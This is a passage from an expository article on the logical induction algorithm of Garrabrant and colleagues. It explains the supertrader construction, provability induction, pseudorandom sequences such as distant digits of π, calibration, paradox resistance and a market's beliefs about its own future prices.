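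Budgeter is also the only part of the algorithm that uses the deductive process. Once the process lists φ, no plausible truth assignment makes φ false. Anyone who sells φ below $1 is then certain to lose money, while buyers risk nothing. The price rises because the sellers' copies run out of money and stop trading.

The deductive process can be very uninformative. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the algorithm might receive only statements such as "#92305 or #19666 is true", with a number in place of each basic sentence. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that the method ignores the internal structure of sentences, such as the link between a claim about a particular number and the claim that such a number exists. The price-setting and the budgets do ignore this structure, but the deductive process eventually lists the theorems that connect such sentences, and a trader's program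 can use the connection earlier if it is written to do so.

### One supertrader

The next step is to list the traders. No program can determine in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues pair every program with every polynomial. On day n, they run the program in each pair for at most the number of steps its polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid formula by then, it places no orders that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears in this list, most of them many times.

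The supertrader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call TradingFirm, adds trader k on day k. It includes a copy of that trader for every whole-dollar budget and multiplies the orders of the copy with budget b by 2^−(k+b). For example, the orders of trader 1's $1 copy are multiplied by 1/4, and those of trader 3's $2 copy by 1/32. The copy with budget b never loses more than b dollars, so the supertrader's total loss is at most the sum of b·2^−(k+b) over all k and b, which is $2.

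The algorithm can add up the copies' orders even though there are infinitely many copies. Only n traders take part by day n, and their formulas give an upper limit on what any of them could have lost. All copies with budgets above that limit behave like the original trader, so the algorithm adds their weights and treats them as a single copy.

On day n, the algorithm uses past prices and the theorems listed so far to write the supertrader's order as a formula, with that day's prices as unknowns. It then searches for prices at which the order can gain at most 2^−n dollars, and publishes them. Any sentence that isn't in the formula gets a price of zero for now.

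### Why no trader can exploit these prices

Suppose an efficiently computable trader, number k in the list, exploits the market. Leaving out its orders before day k changes its net worth by a limited amount, so it still exploits the market if it starts on day k. Its losses are then bounded, so some whole number b is larger than all of them. The copy with budget b never has to shrink an order, so it earns exactly what the trader earns when starting on day k.

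Let X be the trader's net worth from day k onwards under some plausible truth assignment, and let F be the supertrader's net worth under the same assignment. The copy contributes 2^−(k+b)·X to F, and all the other copies together lose at most $2. So

F ≥ 2^−(k+b)·X − 2.

Since X has no upper bound, F has none either. F also never falls below −$2, so the supertrader exploits the market too. But the algorithm sets each day's prices so that the supertrader's total gain stays below $1. This is a contradiction, so no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and the market is a logical inductor.

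The same inequality gives an upper limit on what a trader can gain. Since F is below 1, X is below 3·2^(k+b). If trader number 10 never risks as much as $5, its limit is $98,304. Under the same condition, the limit for trader number 100 is about 10^32 dollars. The criterion requires only that the limit be finite.

Very little of this proof is about logic, and *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) adapts the construction to predicting sequences. It proves that for any countable collection of gamblers (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), there is a forecaster against which no gambler with a finite budget can make an infinite profit. The collection must be countable because the weights have to add up to a finite total.

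### A market with two traders

A market small enough to solve by hand shows how wealth affects prices. Trader A thinks a share in φ is worth 80 cents, and trader B thinks it is worth 30 cents. Each has $10 and orders a number of shares equal to its wealth times the gap between its own valuation and the price p. Their orders cancel when

10(0.8 − p) + 10(0.3 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 0.55. At 55 cents, A buys 2.5 shares from B for $1.375. If the deductive process then lists φ, the shares are worth $2.50, and A has gained $1.125 at B's expense. Suppose that a similar sentence comes up next and the traders value it just as they valued φ. Now A has $11.125 and B has $8.875, so the price is (11.125 × 0.8 + 8.875 × 0.3)/20, or about 57.8 cents. Neither trader has changed its mind, but the market has moved towards the one that was right.

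*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies a market of this kind in which everyone follows the Kelly rule, betting to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. The Kelly order is the order above divided by p(1 − p). This divisor is the same for both traders, so the opening price is again the average of their valuations weighted by wealth. But the bets are about four times as large at that price, so A's success has a larger effect.

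| Betting rule | First price | Shares A buys | A's wealth after | B's wealth after | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth times gap | 55 cents | 2.5 | $11.125 | $8.875 | 57.8 cents |
| Kelly | 55 cents | 10.1 | $14.545 | $5.455 | 66.4 cents |

### How far traders resemble Bayesian hypotheses

The Kelly figures match what a Bayesian would calculate. If we treat A and B as hypotheses with prior probability 1/2 each, then after φ turns out true, A's probability is (0.8 × 0.5)/0.55, or about 0.727, which is also A's share of the $20. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Each round multiplies a Kelly bettor's wealth by the probability the bettor gave to the outcome, divided by the market's probability.

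The market therefore has the same guarantee as Solomonoff's mixture, with a bettor's starting share of the wealth in place of a predictor's weight. The guarantee holds because no bettor can end up with more money than the whole market contains. In a simulation of 100 Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs, an event occurred in 10 of the first 15 rounds. The distribution of wealth across beliefs then matched the Bayesian posterior almost perfectly, with its peak near 2/3.

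Whether the market price matches a Bayesian's estimate depends on the betting rule. A bettor who stakes a fraction of the Kelly amount bets as if it were staking the full amount on a belief between its own and the market's. When all 100 bettors staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price stayed volatile. It followed a weighted frequency in which each past round counted 4% less than the one after it, whereas a Bayesian would have counted every round equally.

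The traders in the logical induction algorithm are even less like Bayesian hypotheses. A hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture assigns a probability to whatever happens, and Bayes' rule uses that probability to update the hypothesis's weight. The trader that compares the prices of φ and "not not φ" assigns no probability to φ, so Bayes' rule can't update its weight. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this a main reason for the method's success, since many traders that each trade on one relationship between prices can together produce prices that satisfy all of those relationships. This works only because a trader's orders can depend on the current prices, which already reflect every trader's orders, including its own. The experts in a standard Bayesian mixture make their predictions without access to the combined forecast.

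Traders' weights also change differently from those of Bayesian hypotheses. Suppose trader k's worst plausible net worth so far is −m dollars, for a whole number m. Its copies with budgets up to m have retired, and the rest have a total weight of 2^−(k+m). Each further dollar of possible loss halves that weight. Gains never raise it, although they give the trader more room before the next copy retires. A successful trader can gain more influence only if its own formula specifies larger orders. A trader can also lose weight because of losses under truth assignments that later prove impossible, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis loses weight only through what the reasoner has observed.

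### The order of the list

The construction works for any list that contains every efficiently computable trader, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave the order open. The order has a large effect on early prices. Suppose that one trader, the optimist, always orders 0.8 − p shares of φ at price p, another, the pessimist, orders 0.3 − p, and no other trader trades φ. Before any budget runs out, the copies of trader number k have a total weight of 2^−k. If the optimist is number 1 and the pessimist number 2, the optimist has twice the weight, and the price on day 2 is about 63 cents. If they swap numbers, it is about 47 cents. If the optimist is number 1 and the pessimist number 11, the pessimist doesn't affect the price until day 11, and then lowers it from 80 cents by about a twentieth of a cent.

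Solomonoff induction involves a similar choice, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In both methods, the choice introduces a bias before any evidence arrives. Every ordering leads to the same final price for a sentence that the deductive process eventually proves or refutes, but two orderings may give different prices forever for a sentence it never settles.

A better algorithm would not remove the bias, because some such choice is built into the criterion. According to the forum post *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, a market of this general kind can reproduce the prices of any logical inductor if the designer chooses the right budgets for the polynomial-time traders and adds the right extra trader. Those two choices account for all the differences between logical inductors. It is less clear whether the order of the traders can also determine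 what an agent does, because another post, *passing troll bridge*, found a flaw in an early argument that different inductors may settle on different actions.

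## Predicting slow programs and distant digits of π

Every logical inductor learns certain patterns long before the deductive process can confirm them, whatever order its traders come in. One example involves a program that always gives one of three outputs but is too slow to run. The other involves a series of digits of π too far out for anyone to compute.

### A program too slow to run

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a program, prg, that takes a whole number n and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms do not prove that it does so for every n. The program takes longer to run for each successive n.

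A program can output only 0, 1 or 2 on every input without Peano arithmetic (PA) being able to prove that it always does. Let prg be the program that, on input n, checks every text of at most 2^n characters, counts the valid proofs in PA, and outputs the remainder when the count is divided by 3. If any of the proofs ends in a contradiction, prg outputs 3 instead. PA is consistent, so this never happens. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that prg never outputs 3. For any particular n, PA can prove that prg does not output 3, because a complete record of the run is a proof. On input 10, prg has to check every text of up to 1,024 characters, which no computer could finish.

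Let φₙ be the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2", and let f(n) be the day on which the deductive process settles it. However slow the run, φₙ itself is quick to write, since only the number n changes from one sentence to the next. The relevant theorem, *provability induction*, needs nothing more:

- Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be theorems, and suppose that a program can write out φₙ in time polynomial in n. Then Pₙ(φₙ), the price of φₙ on day n, approaches $1 as n grows.
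- If the theory refutes every sentence in the sequence instead, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches $0.

So after some day, φₙ always costs at least 99 cents on day n, which is f(n) − n days before the process settles it. This holds no matter how fast f grows.

To prove this, suppose that φₙ costs less than 90 cents on day n for infinitely many n. A trader can buy one share on the first such day, wait until the process settles that sentence, and then buy the next underpriced share. It never has more than 90 cents at risk, gains at least 10 cents on each share, and can repeat this forever, so it exploits the market. No quick trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price falls below 90 cents only finitely many times. The same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below $1.

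The trader may profit extremely slowly. If the process settles φₙ on day 2ⁿ and the price is stuck at 80 cents, the trader buys on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. Its total profit reaches $1 only on day 2^65,536, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. A cleverer trader could profit faster, but the definition of exploitation has no deadline, so the theorem gives no date by which the prices become accurate.

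This sketch needs two changes to become a legitimate trader. First, its orders must vary continuously with the price, so it buys a full share at 90 cents or less, nothing at 95 cents or more, and a proportionate fraction in between. Second, it must work out which of its old shares the process has settled, and a full check by truth table could take too long. On day n, it checks each sentence against the list of theorems from every day so far, spending at most n steps on each list, or about n² steps per sentence. It treats a sentence as unsettled until one of these checks succeeds. It may record a payout late, but it never records one too early, and it never holds more than one unsettled share in total.

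### What it means to learn in time

A market can easily reach the right prices eventually, but reaching them early is difficult. For example, a market could price every sentence at $0 until a proof appears and at $1 afterwards. It would give away shares in φₙ until day f(n), and the trader above would exploit it.

Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market assigns probabilities pₙ to sentences φₙ "in a timely manner" if, for every ε > 0, there is a day N such that |Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ| < ε for all n > N. This is a condition on the diagonal of the spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day.

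By day n, the inductor can also learn to price sentences well beyond the nth. A program can quickly write the theorems φ₁, φ₄, φ₉, φ₁₆ and so on, so provability induction applies to them too, and for large enough n the inductor prices the n²th sentence near $1 by day n. The same holds for any other polynomial. If the final prices of a sequence follow a pattern that a quick program can compute, then for large n the price of φₙ stays close to that pattern on every day from n onwards.

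A related theorem, which covers patterns that no quick program can compute, shows that a logical inductor cannot keep postponing the same correction. If the price of φₙ always rises to at least 60 cents after day n, then its price on day n cannot be 40 cents for infinitely many n. Otherwise, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 cents and sell at 60 without waiting for any proof.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many mathematical formulas without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before checking it, even if he couldn't prove it, because he had learned that Ramanujan's formulas were usually correct.

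### Three prices that add up to a dollar

Although prg(n) is always 0, 1 or 2, provability induction does not apply to the sentences "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2", because each is true for some n and false for others. The prices of the three sentences can still be tested for consistency with one another.

Exactly one of the three sentences is true for each n, and PA can prove this by running the program. The three prices on day n therefore approach a total of $1. If they kept adding up to $1.10, a trader could sell one share of each for $1.10. At first, some plausible truth assignment may make all three sentences true, in which case the trader would owe $3 and be $1.90 behind. Once the process has established that exactly one is true, the trader owes $1 and is 10 cents ahead. The trader can repeat this forever with limited risk by keeping only one such bundle open at a time.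 If the prices kept adding up to 90 cents, it would buy one share of each instead.

This works for any number of mutually exclusive sentences, and for every other relationship that can be written as a linear inequality. Let

Aₙ = c + a₁φ₁ + … + aₖφₖ,

where the sentences and coefficients may change with n. A quick program must be able to write them out, and the sizes of c and the coefficients must add up to less than some fixed bound. (The coefficients may also depend continuously on the market's prices.) The value of Aₙ under a truth assignment comes from replacing each true sentence with 1 and each false one with 0. Its price, Pₙ(Aₙ), comes from replacing each sentence with its price. If the value of Aₙ is at least b under every truth assignment consistent with the theory, for all n, then Pₙ(Aₙ) eventually stays above b − ε for every ε > 0.

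| What the theory implies for each n | Constraint on truth values | What happens to the prices on day n |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of φ, ψ and χ is true | φ + ψ + χ − 1 = 0 | They approach a total of $1 |
| φ implies ψ | ψ − φ ≥ 0 | Any amount by which φ costs more than ψ shrinks to zero |
| Exactly three of seven sentences are true | the sum of all seven − 3 = 0 | They approach a total of $3 |

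Provability induction is the simplest case, in which Aₙ is just φₙ and b is 1. The strongest version, *affine coherence*, also brings in the final price P∞ that each sentence approaches:

lim inf (lowest value of Aₙ) ≤ lim inf P∞(Aₙ) ≤ lim inf Pₙ(Aₙ).

Here "lowest value" means the lowest over all truth assignments consistent with the theory. The lim inf of a sequence is the lowest level that its terms keep coming arbitrarily close to, however late in the sequence. The matching inequalities hold for upper limits. So if the final prices satisfy a tighter constraint than the theory imposes, the prices on day n also come to satisfy it as n grows.

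Affine coherence is a weaker form of full coherence, which requires logical omniscience. After enough time, a logical inductor approximately satisfies P(A) ≤ P(B) for each sequence of implications from A to B that a quick program can list, rather than for every implication at once.

Individual prices can still move under these constraints. The process may refute one of the seven sentences, and the inductor may find that another probably follows from something it already prices highly. For large n, the seven prices still add up to about $3 as these changes happen. The prices can therefore fit a relationship between the sentences without showing which of them are true.

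### Programs that halt

Provability induction also produces good predictions about whether programs halt. Suppose a quick program can list a sequence of programs and inputs, and every listed program halts on its input. The price on day n of "the nth program halts on its input" approaches $1, because a complete record of each run proves that the program halts. The listed programs can take arbitrarily long to halt, since only the program that lists them has to be quick.

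A market that priced every such claim at $1 would do equally well on this test. But a logical inductor also learns to price the claims near zero when they concern a quickly generated sequence of programs that provably run forever. For any computable function f, it also learns not to expect a program that never halts to halt within f(n) steps, even if no one can prove that the program runs forever. Running the program for f(n) steps is enough to refute the claim that it halts within that time.

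None of this contradicts Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem. The first two results each concern a sequence of programs that all halt or all provably never halt. A list of all possible programs includes both programs that halt and programs that don't, and no program can correctly separate them all.

These predictions can help an agent judge what another program will do. Levine discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates with another if it can prove that the other will cooperate in return. When its proof search is limited, FairBot treats a claim whose proof is slightly too long the same as a false one. If a quick program can list a sequence of opponents that all provably cooperate, a logical inductor comes to assign their cooperation a probability near 1, even when the proofs are far too long for such a search to find.

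### Digits that look random

When nobody can quickly tell which sentences in a sequence are true, a sensible reasoner relies on how often such sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example "the Ack(n,n)th decimal digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. In its usual form, Ack(1,1) is 3, Ack(2,2) is 7, Ack(3,3) is 61, and Ack(4,4) has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Each sentence is still short, and a long enough calculation would show whether it is true.

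About a tenth of these sentences should be true, so 10 cents seems the right price. But the digits of π are fixed, so any definition of "apparently random" must account for what the reasoner can compute.

The theory of algorithmic randomness similarly defines a random sequence as one on which no betting strategy in a certain class can win without limit. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) emphasises that the choice of class matters, since two standard definitions, computable randomness and Martin-Löf randomness, use different classes. It also proves that, for a suitable class of price histories, a binary sequence is computably random exactly when every computable trader with a fixed credit limit makes only bounded gains. The digits of π fail that test because a program can compute them and bet accordingly, though they may still look random to traders with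 less computing time.

Garrabrant and colleagues' definition uses *weightings*, which give each sentence φᵢ a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to infinity. If every weight is 0 or 1, the weighting picks out infinitely many of the sentences. A polynomial-time program must be able to output a formula for each weight, and the formula may depend continuously on the market's prices so far. One weighting might pick every fifth sentence, and another might favour the sentences that the market prices above 12 cents.

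Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose that the theory settles every φᵢ. The sequence is *pseudorandom with frequency p* if, for every such weighting,

(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) approaches p as n grows.

A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if a fraction p of them are true and no quick method can pick out a subset that is true more or less often than the rest. If a quick program can write the sentences in such a sequence, then Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the nth sentence on day n, approaches p. For example, if a tenth of the digits of π at the chosen positions are sevens and no quick method can predict which, the day-n price of the sentence "the nth of these digits is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Once the process has calculated a particular digit, the price of the sentence about it moves to $0 or $1.

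The proof shows why the weights may depend on prices. Suppose the price on day n is below 6 cents for infinitely many n. A trader buys a full share at 6 cents or less, nothing at 8 cents or more, and a fraction in between. It never holds more than one unsettled share in total. The amounts it buys are a weighting of the permitted kind, so the proportion of its shares that pay out approaches 10% and eventually stays above 9%. The trader pays at most 8 cents a share, so after buying S shares it is ahead by at least S/100 dollars, minus up to $1 for shares that are still unsettled. S grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market. If the market overprices the sentences instead, the trader sells.

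Provability induction follows as the case p = 1. When every sentence is true, every weighting gives a frequency of 1, so the result requires no assumption about what is hard to predict. The result about π does depend on such an assumption, which Garrabrant and colleagues do not prove.

A stronger version of the theorem allows the frequency to vary with n. Suppose a fast program, helper, sometimes outputs 17, and prg(n) is 2 in 60% of the cases where helper(n) is 17. If no other quick method improves the prediction in those cases, the price of "prg(n) = 2" approaches 60 cents in them, and the prices of the other two outputs approach a total of 40 cents.

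### Why good forecasts can have a bad record

These theorems show that the prices will follow a given pattern. We can also ask how far to trust a given price. A forecaster is *well calibrated* if, among the claims it gives a probability near p, the fraction that are true is about p. Garrabrant and colleagues show with an artificial example that even an excellent reasoner can fail this test.

"Logical Induction" gives an example in which sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in the kth cluster is true if the Ack(k,k)th digit of π is even, and false if it is odd. Someone who cannot compute the digit should price each sentence at 50 cents. Suppose the tenth cluster, with its billion sentences, turns out to be true. At least 90% of all the sentences so far are then true, and the prices look far too low. If the eleventh cluster turns out to be false, its ten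 billion sentences bring the proportion down to 10% or less, and the prices look far too high. The proportion keeps swinging forever, and the forecaster looks well calibrated only on the rare days when it passes 50%.

The forecaster could instead be tested on its probability for each sentence given the truth values of all the earlier ones. This might handle clusters better, since the second sentence in a cluster is certain once the first is known. However, 30 earlier sentences have more than a billion possible combinations of truth values. Calculating the plain probability of the next sentence would require combining the conditional probabilities for all of them, and the small errors in each could add up to a large one.

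The calibration theorem avoids the difficulty with a weaker claim about sequences like these. It applies to any quickly written sequence of sentences that the theory settles, and it concerns the sentences whose price on day n is between a and b, with those near the edges of the range counting only in part. If there are infinitely many such sentences and the proportion that are true approaches a limit, that limit is between a and b. If the proportion has no limit, it still comes arbitrarily close to some value in that range infinitely often. For example, if a logical inductor prices infinitely many sentences near 80 cents and the proportion of them that are true has a limit, that limit is about 80%.

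Calibration alone is a low standard. If every even-numbered sentence is true and every odd-numbered one is false, a forecaster who gives each of them 50% is perfectly calibrated and has missed an obvious pattern. A stronger test looks for bias in any set of sentences that a quick method can pick out. With the same weights as before, the average bias after n sentences is

[w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

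A logical inductor's average bias comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and if it has a limit, the limit is zero. A forecaster that always gives 50% fails this test on the even-numbered sentences, where its average bias stays at −0.5.

On the clusters, the average bias may still swing without settling, because the market lacks feedback. It has to price a whole cluster, and many later ones, before anyone can compute the first digit. A weather forecaster would have the same problem if they had to issue a billion forecasts before learning whether it rained on the first day.

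With good feedback, the average bias does approach zero, so no quick method can find a lasting bias in the prices. Good feedback means that the weighting gives weight only to sentences on certain days, spaced so that a program can work out whether each one is true before the next one comes up. More precisely, if those days are f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, the program must settle the sentence from day f(k) in a number of steps at most proportional to f(k+1), and f must be computable in time polynomial in its output.

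Similar spacing gives the right price for the clusters. Garrabrant and colleagues relax the definition of pseudorandomness so that it covers only "patient" weightings, which put a limited amount of weight on sentences between any day n and a much later day. If that later day comes after the end of the cluster, no cluster can contribute more than a fixed amount of weight, however many sentences it contains. The clusters then count as pseudorandom with frequency 50%, again assuming that the digits are hard to predict, and the price on day n approaches 50 cents. A logical inductor's record on these sentences may look very poor on most days even though its prices are as good as any quick method could produce.

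### Do logical inductors learn too much?

The result about π depends on choosing digits that are extremely far out. The abstract of the 2016 paper uses a simpler example, in which a logical inductor gives about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n if late digits are hard to predict. But a polynomial-time trader has enough time on day n to compute the nth digit, because known methods compute the first n digits of π in only slightly more than n steps (n times a power of log n).

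The same is true in binary. Let ψₙ be "the nth binary digit of π is 1" if that digit is 1, and "the nth binary digit of π is 0" if it is 0. A polynomial-time program can compute the digit and output ψₙ, and every ψₙ is a theorem. By provability induction, the price of ψₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows. So for large enough n, a logical inductor assigns a probability near 1 to the correct value of the nth digit by day n.

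This seems too much to ask of a bounded mind. A sensible person notices that the binary digits of π follow no obvious rule and gives each a probability of 1/2 until they have a reason to calculate it. They don't do this for "the nth decimal digit of 1/3 is a 3", because one short argument covers every n. Under the criterion, though, the inductor must learn any pattern that a quick program can calculate, even if no short argument covers every case. The problem is worse than this objection suggests, because provability induction also applies to ψ₁, ψ₄, ψ₉ and so on. The inductor must therefore eventually get the n²th digit right by day n, and likewise the n¹⁰th.

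Part of the answer is that the inductor must have more time than its traders, since otherwise they could reproduce its calculations. Getting the nth digit right by day n requires only a calculation that takes little more than n steps, without any special insight into π. A reasoner that could easily have done this calculation but still gave the digit a probability of 1/2 would be ignoring something it could know.

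Another possible answer is to limit the traders' time more strictly, since the definition doesn't require polynomial time. The limit determines how soon a trader can compute a given digit. The days below are approximate because they leave out the power of the logarithm and constant factors.

| Steps a trader may take on day n | First day on which it can compute the millionth digit |
|---|---|
| n² | about day 1,000 |
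| n | about day 1,000,000 |
| √n | about day 1,000,000,000,000 |

A limit of n² steps doesn't answer the objection, because a trader can still compute the nth digit well before day n. A limit of √n steps prevents this. If the digits look random to every trader under that limit, the price of "the nth binary digit is 1" can stay near 50 cents on day n and move to $0 or $1 later. The sensible person behaves the same way, so a strict enough limit answers the objection for the digits of π.

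Garrabrant and colleagues warn that a market built to resist exploitation only by linear-time traders would lose some of a logical inductor's properties. For example, their proof of provability induction uses a trader that spends about n² steps on each sentence it has bought, checking whether the deductive process has settled that sentence. A trader that checked less often might work within a tighter time limit, but the theorem would need a new proof.

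A time limit also fails to separate insight from brute calculation. When n is an odd prime, checking whether 2ⁿ − 1 is prime by trying every possible divisor takes exponentially many steps. The Lucas–Lehmer test is a shortcut that needs only about n multiplications of n-digit binary numbers, or slightly more than n² steps. A trader limited to n steps on day n could compute the thousandth digit of π long before it could use this shortcut to check whether 2^1009 − 1 is prime. Tightening the limit therefore rules out the Lucas–Lehmer test before it rules out the brute calculation of π that prompted the objection.

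Admitting only traders with short programs would not help either, since a few lines of code can print the digits of π. The digits of 1/3 differ from those of π in that one short argument settles every digit of 1/3, and neither running time nor program length captures this difference.

The objection is stronger when applied to all sequences together. Computing any single digit of π takes little work, but the criterion requires the same effort for every sequence that some fast program can compute, whether or not anyone cares about the answers. A bounded mind has to choose which calculations are worth doing. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm does not make this choice, and that there is no obvious way to direct it towards a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

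## A sentence about its own price

A market's prices don't affect the digits of π, but they can determine whether a sentence about those prices is true. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". The market has to quote a price for χₙ on day n, but no price seems right, because any price below 50 cents makes χₙ true and any other price makes it false.

χₙ is false if its price is $1, which is not below 50 cents, and true if its price is $0. A reasoner that could only accept or reject sentences would be wrong either way, and would reverse its verdict each time it noticed the mistake. Prices in between are also wrong, because a share is worth $1 if it costs 49 cents and nothing if it costs 50. Garrabrant and colleagues call χₙ a probabilistic version of the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". They think it is closest to the paradox of the unexpected hanging, in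 which a judge promises to hang a prisoner on a day when the prisoner does not expect it.

### How the price settles

A trader whose orders jump from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit from χₙ at any price the market set. The criterion excludes such traders by requiring orders to vary continuously with prices.

A continuous version, trader A, orders 100(0.5 − p) shares at price p, up to one share either way. It buys a full share at 49 cents, sells a full share at 51, and orders nothing at 50. If A is the only trader, the market price is exactly 50 cents, and χₙ is false. If this happened every day, every sentence in the sequence would be false, and another trader, B, might try to profit by selling a tenth of a share each day. The two orders would then cancel when 100(0.5 − p) = 0.1, at a price of 49.9 cents. χₙ is true at that price, so B would lose money.

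| B's order | Price of χₙ | χₙ | B's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 cents | false | 0 |
| sell 0.1 shares | 49.9 cents | true | loses 5.01 cents |
| buy 0.1 shares | 50.1 cents | false | loses 5.01 cents |

B had noticed a real pattern, but its own order was large enough to break the pattern.

The general result is called *paradox resistance*. For any fraction p strictly between 0 and 1, let χₙ be true exactly when its price on day n is below p. In a logical inductor, Pₙ(χₙ) approaches p as n grows. For example, let p be 50 cents, and suppose that χₙ costs less than 49 cents on infinitely many days. A trader buys a full share at 49 cents or less, nothing at 50 cents or more, and a fraction in between. It waits for the deductive process to settle each purchase before making the next. Since it buys only below 50 cents, every share it buys is worth $1, so it gains at least 50 cents a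 share and its total profit grows without limit. A similar trader that sells above 50 cents rules out prices that keep rising above 51. The same argument works for any smaller margin.

Each χₙ is still either true or false. After day n, anyone with enough time can rerun the market's program and find the exact price, which settles whether χₙ is true. The price of χₙ then moves to $1 or $0. On day n itself, the answer depends on a difference too small for quick traders to use. If the threshold is 80 cents, the price might be 79.9999 cents on one day and 80.0001 on another. The results on bias from the previous section imply that the proportion of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often. If we count only days far enough apart for a program to compute each price before the next such day, the proportion approaches 80%. The price therefore falls just below the threshold on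 about four in five of those days, and no quick method can reliably tell which ones.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner. The friend asks a person how likely it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, they will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If the person becomes confident that the claim is true, that confidence is a reason to expect it to be false, and vice versa. Their probability keeps returning to 80%, until they can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will show.

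### Beliefs about today's prices

Most sentences about prices are not paradoxical, and a logical inductor learns to price them correctly. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be sentences that a quick program can write out, and let aₙ and bₙ be bounds that such a program can specify, possibly as continuous formulas in the market's prices. Choose margins δₙ > 0 that a quick program can compute and that shrink to zero. The *introspection* theorem states that there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

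- if Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the sentence "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" costs more than 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is below aₙ − δₙ or above bₙ + δₙ, that sentence costs less than εₙ.

Suppose φₙ costs 72 cents and the margin is one cent. For large n, the sentence "φₙ costs between 70 and 80 cents today" then costs nearly $1. If φₙ costs 70.1 cents instead, the theorem guarantees nothing until the margin falls below a tenth of a cent.

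A trader can enforce this without running the market's program, because its formula takes the day's prices as inputs. To trade the sentence "φₙ costs more than 70 cents today", it buys no shares of that sentence when φₙ costs 70 cents or less, one share when φₙ costs 71 cents or more, and a fraction of a share in between. It buys only when the sentence is true, so the market cannot keep underpricing true sentences of this kind.

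The margin can keep shrinking but can never be zero. Suppose it were zero and εₙ were ten cents. If χₙ cost less than 50 cents, the sentence "χₙ costs less than 50 cents" would have to cost more than 90, but that sentence is χₙ itself, so this is a contradiction. If χₙ cost 50 cents or more, it would have to cost less than 10, which is also a contradiction. With a margin of one cent, the theorem doesn't constrain χₙ's price when it is between 49 and 51 cents, and paradox resistance keeps the price in that range. An inductor can therefore know its own probabilities to any fixed number of decimal places, given enough time, but it can't always know whether they are above or below a given number.

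### Beliefs about later prices

An agent that plans ahead also needs beliefs about what it will believe later. A market can express these as expectations. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 that some formula defines, such as the market's own price for φ on a later day. On day n, the market's expectation of X is the average price of the n sentences

"X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n", …, "X > (n−1)/n".

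If the market is certain that X is 0.72, then on day 100 it prices 72 of these sentences at $1 and 28 at $0, so the average is 0.72. The more obvious method, pricing the claim that X falls in each small interval and adding up the results, could give a total above 1, because a market that has not yet learned that X has only one value might price several intervals highly.

Let f(n) be a day after day n that a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n). Write Eₙ for the market's expectation on day n. For any quantities Xₙ and sentences φₙ that a quick program can write out, Garrabrant and colleagues prove two results about what the market expects on day n:

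- *expected future expectations*: Eₙ(Xₙ) − Eₙ("E_f(n)(Xₙ)") approaches 0;
- *no expected net update*: Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ("P_f(n)(φₙ)") approaches 0.

If the market gives equal probability to φ costing 90 cents or 30 cents next month, φ should cost about 60 cents today. Ordinary probability theory has the same rule for beliefs that change with new evidence. A detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them of Miss Scarlet's guilt should already be convinced. An inductor's beliefs also change as it thinks for longer, and the theorems cover those changes too.

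The proof uses the market's introspection on day f(n). By then the market has learned to price statements about its own prices, so its expectation of φₙ's price that day almost equals the actual price. Suppose that φₙ costs 60 cents today but the market expects it to cost 70 on day f(n). A trader can buy a share in φₙ and sell a bundle of shares that pays whatever φₙ costs on day f(n). On that day the share and the bundle cost nearly the same, so the trader can reverse both trades and keep about ten cents without waiting for a proof of φₙ. Such gaps therefore can't recur forever.

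### How much to trust a later belief

The average of future beliefs doesn't determine how the market should respond to a particular one. Suppose a reasoner thinks today that a claim is unlikely but learns that it will be 90% sure of the claim next month. The *self-trust* theorem implies that, conditional on this information, it should now give the claim a probability of at least 90%, apart from a shrinking error.

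To state the theorem exactly, let p be a probability and let δₙ be a small positive number. Let Cₙ be 0 if φₙ will cost p or less on day f(n), 1 if it will cost more than p + δₙ, and a fraction that rises steadily in between. Count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

Eₙ(φₙ · Cₙ) ≥ p · Eₙ(Cₙ) − εₙ, where εₙ shrinks to zero.

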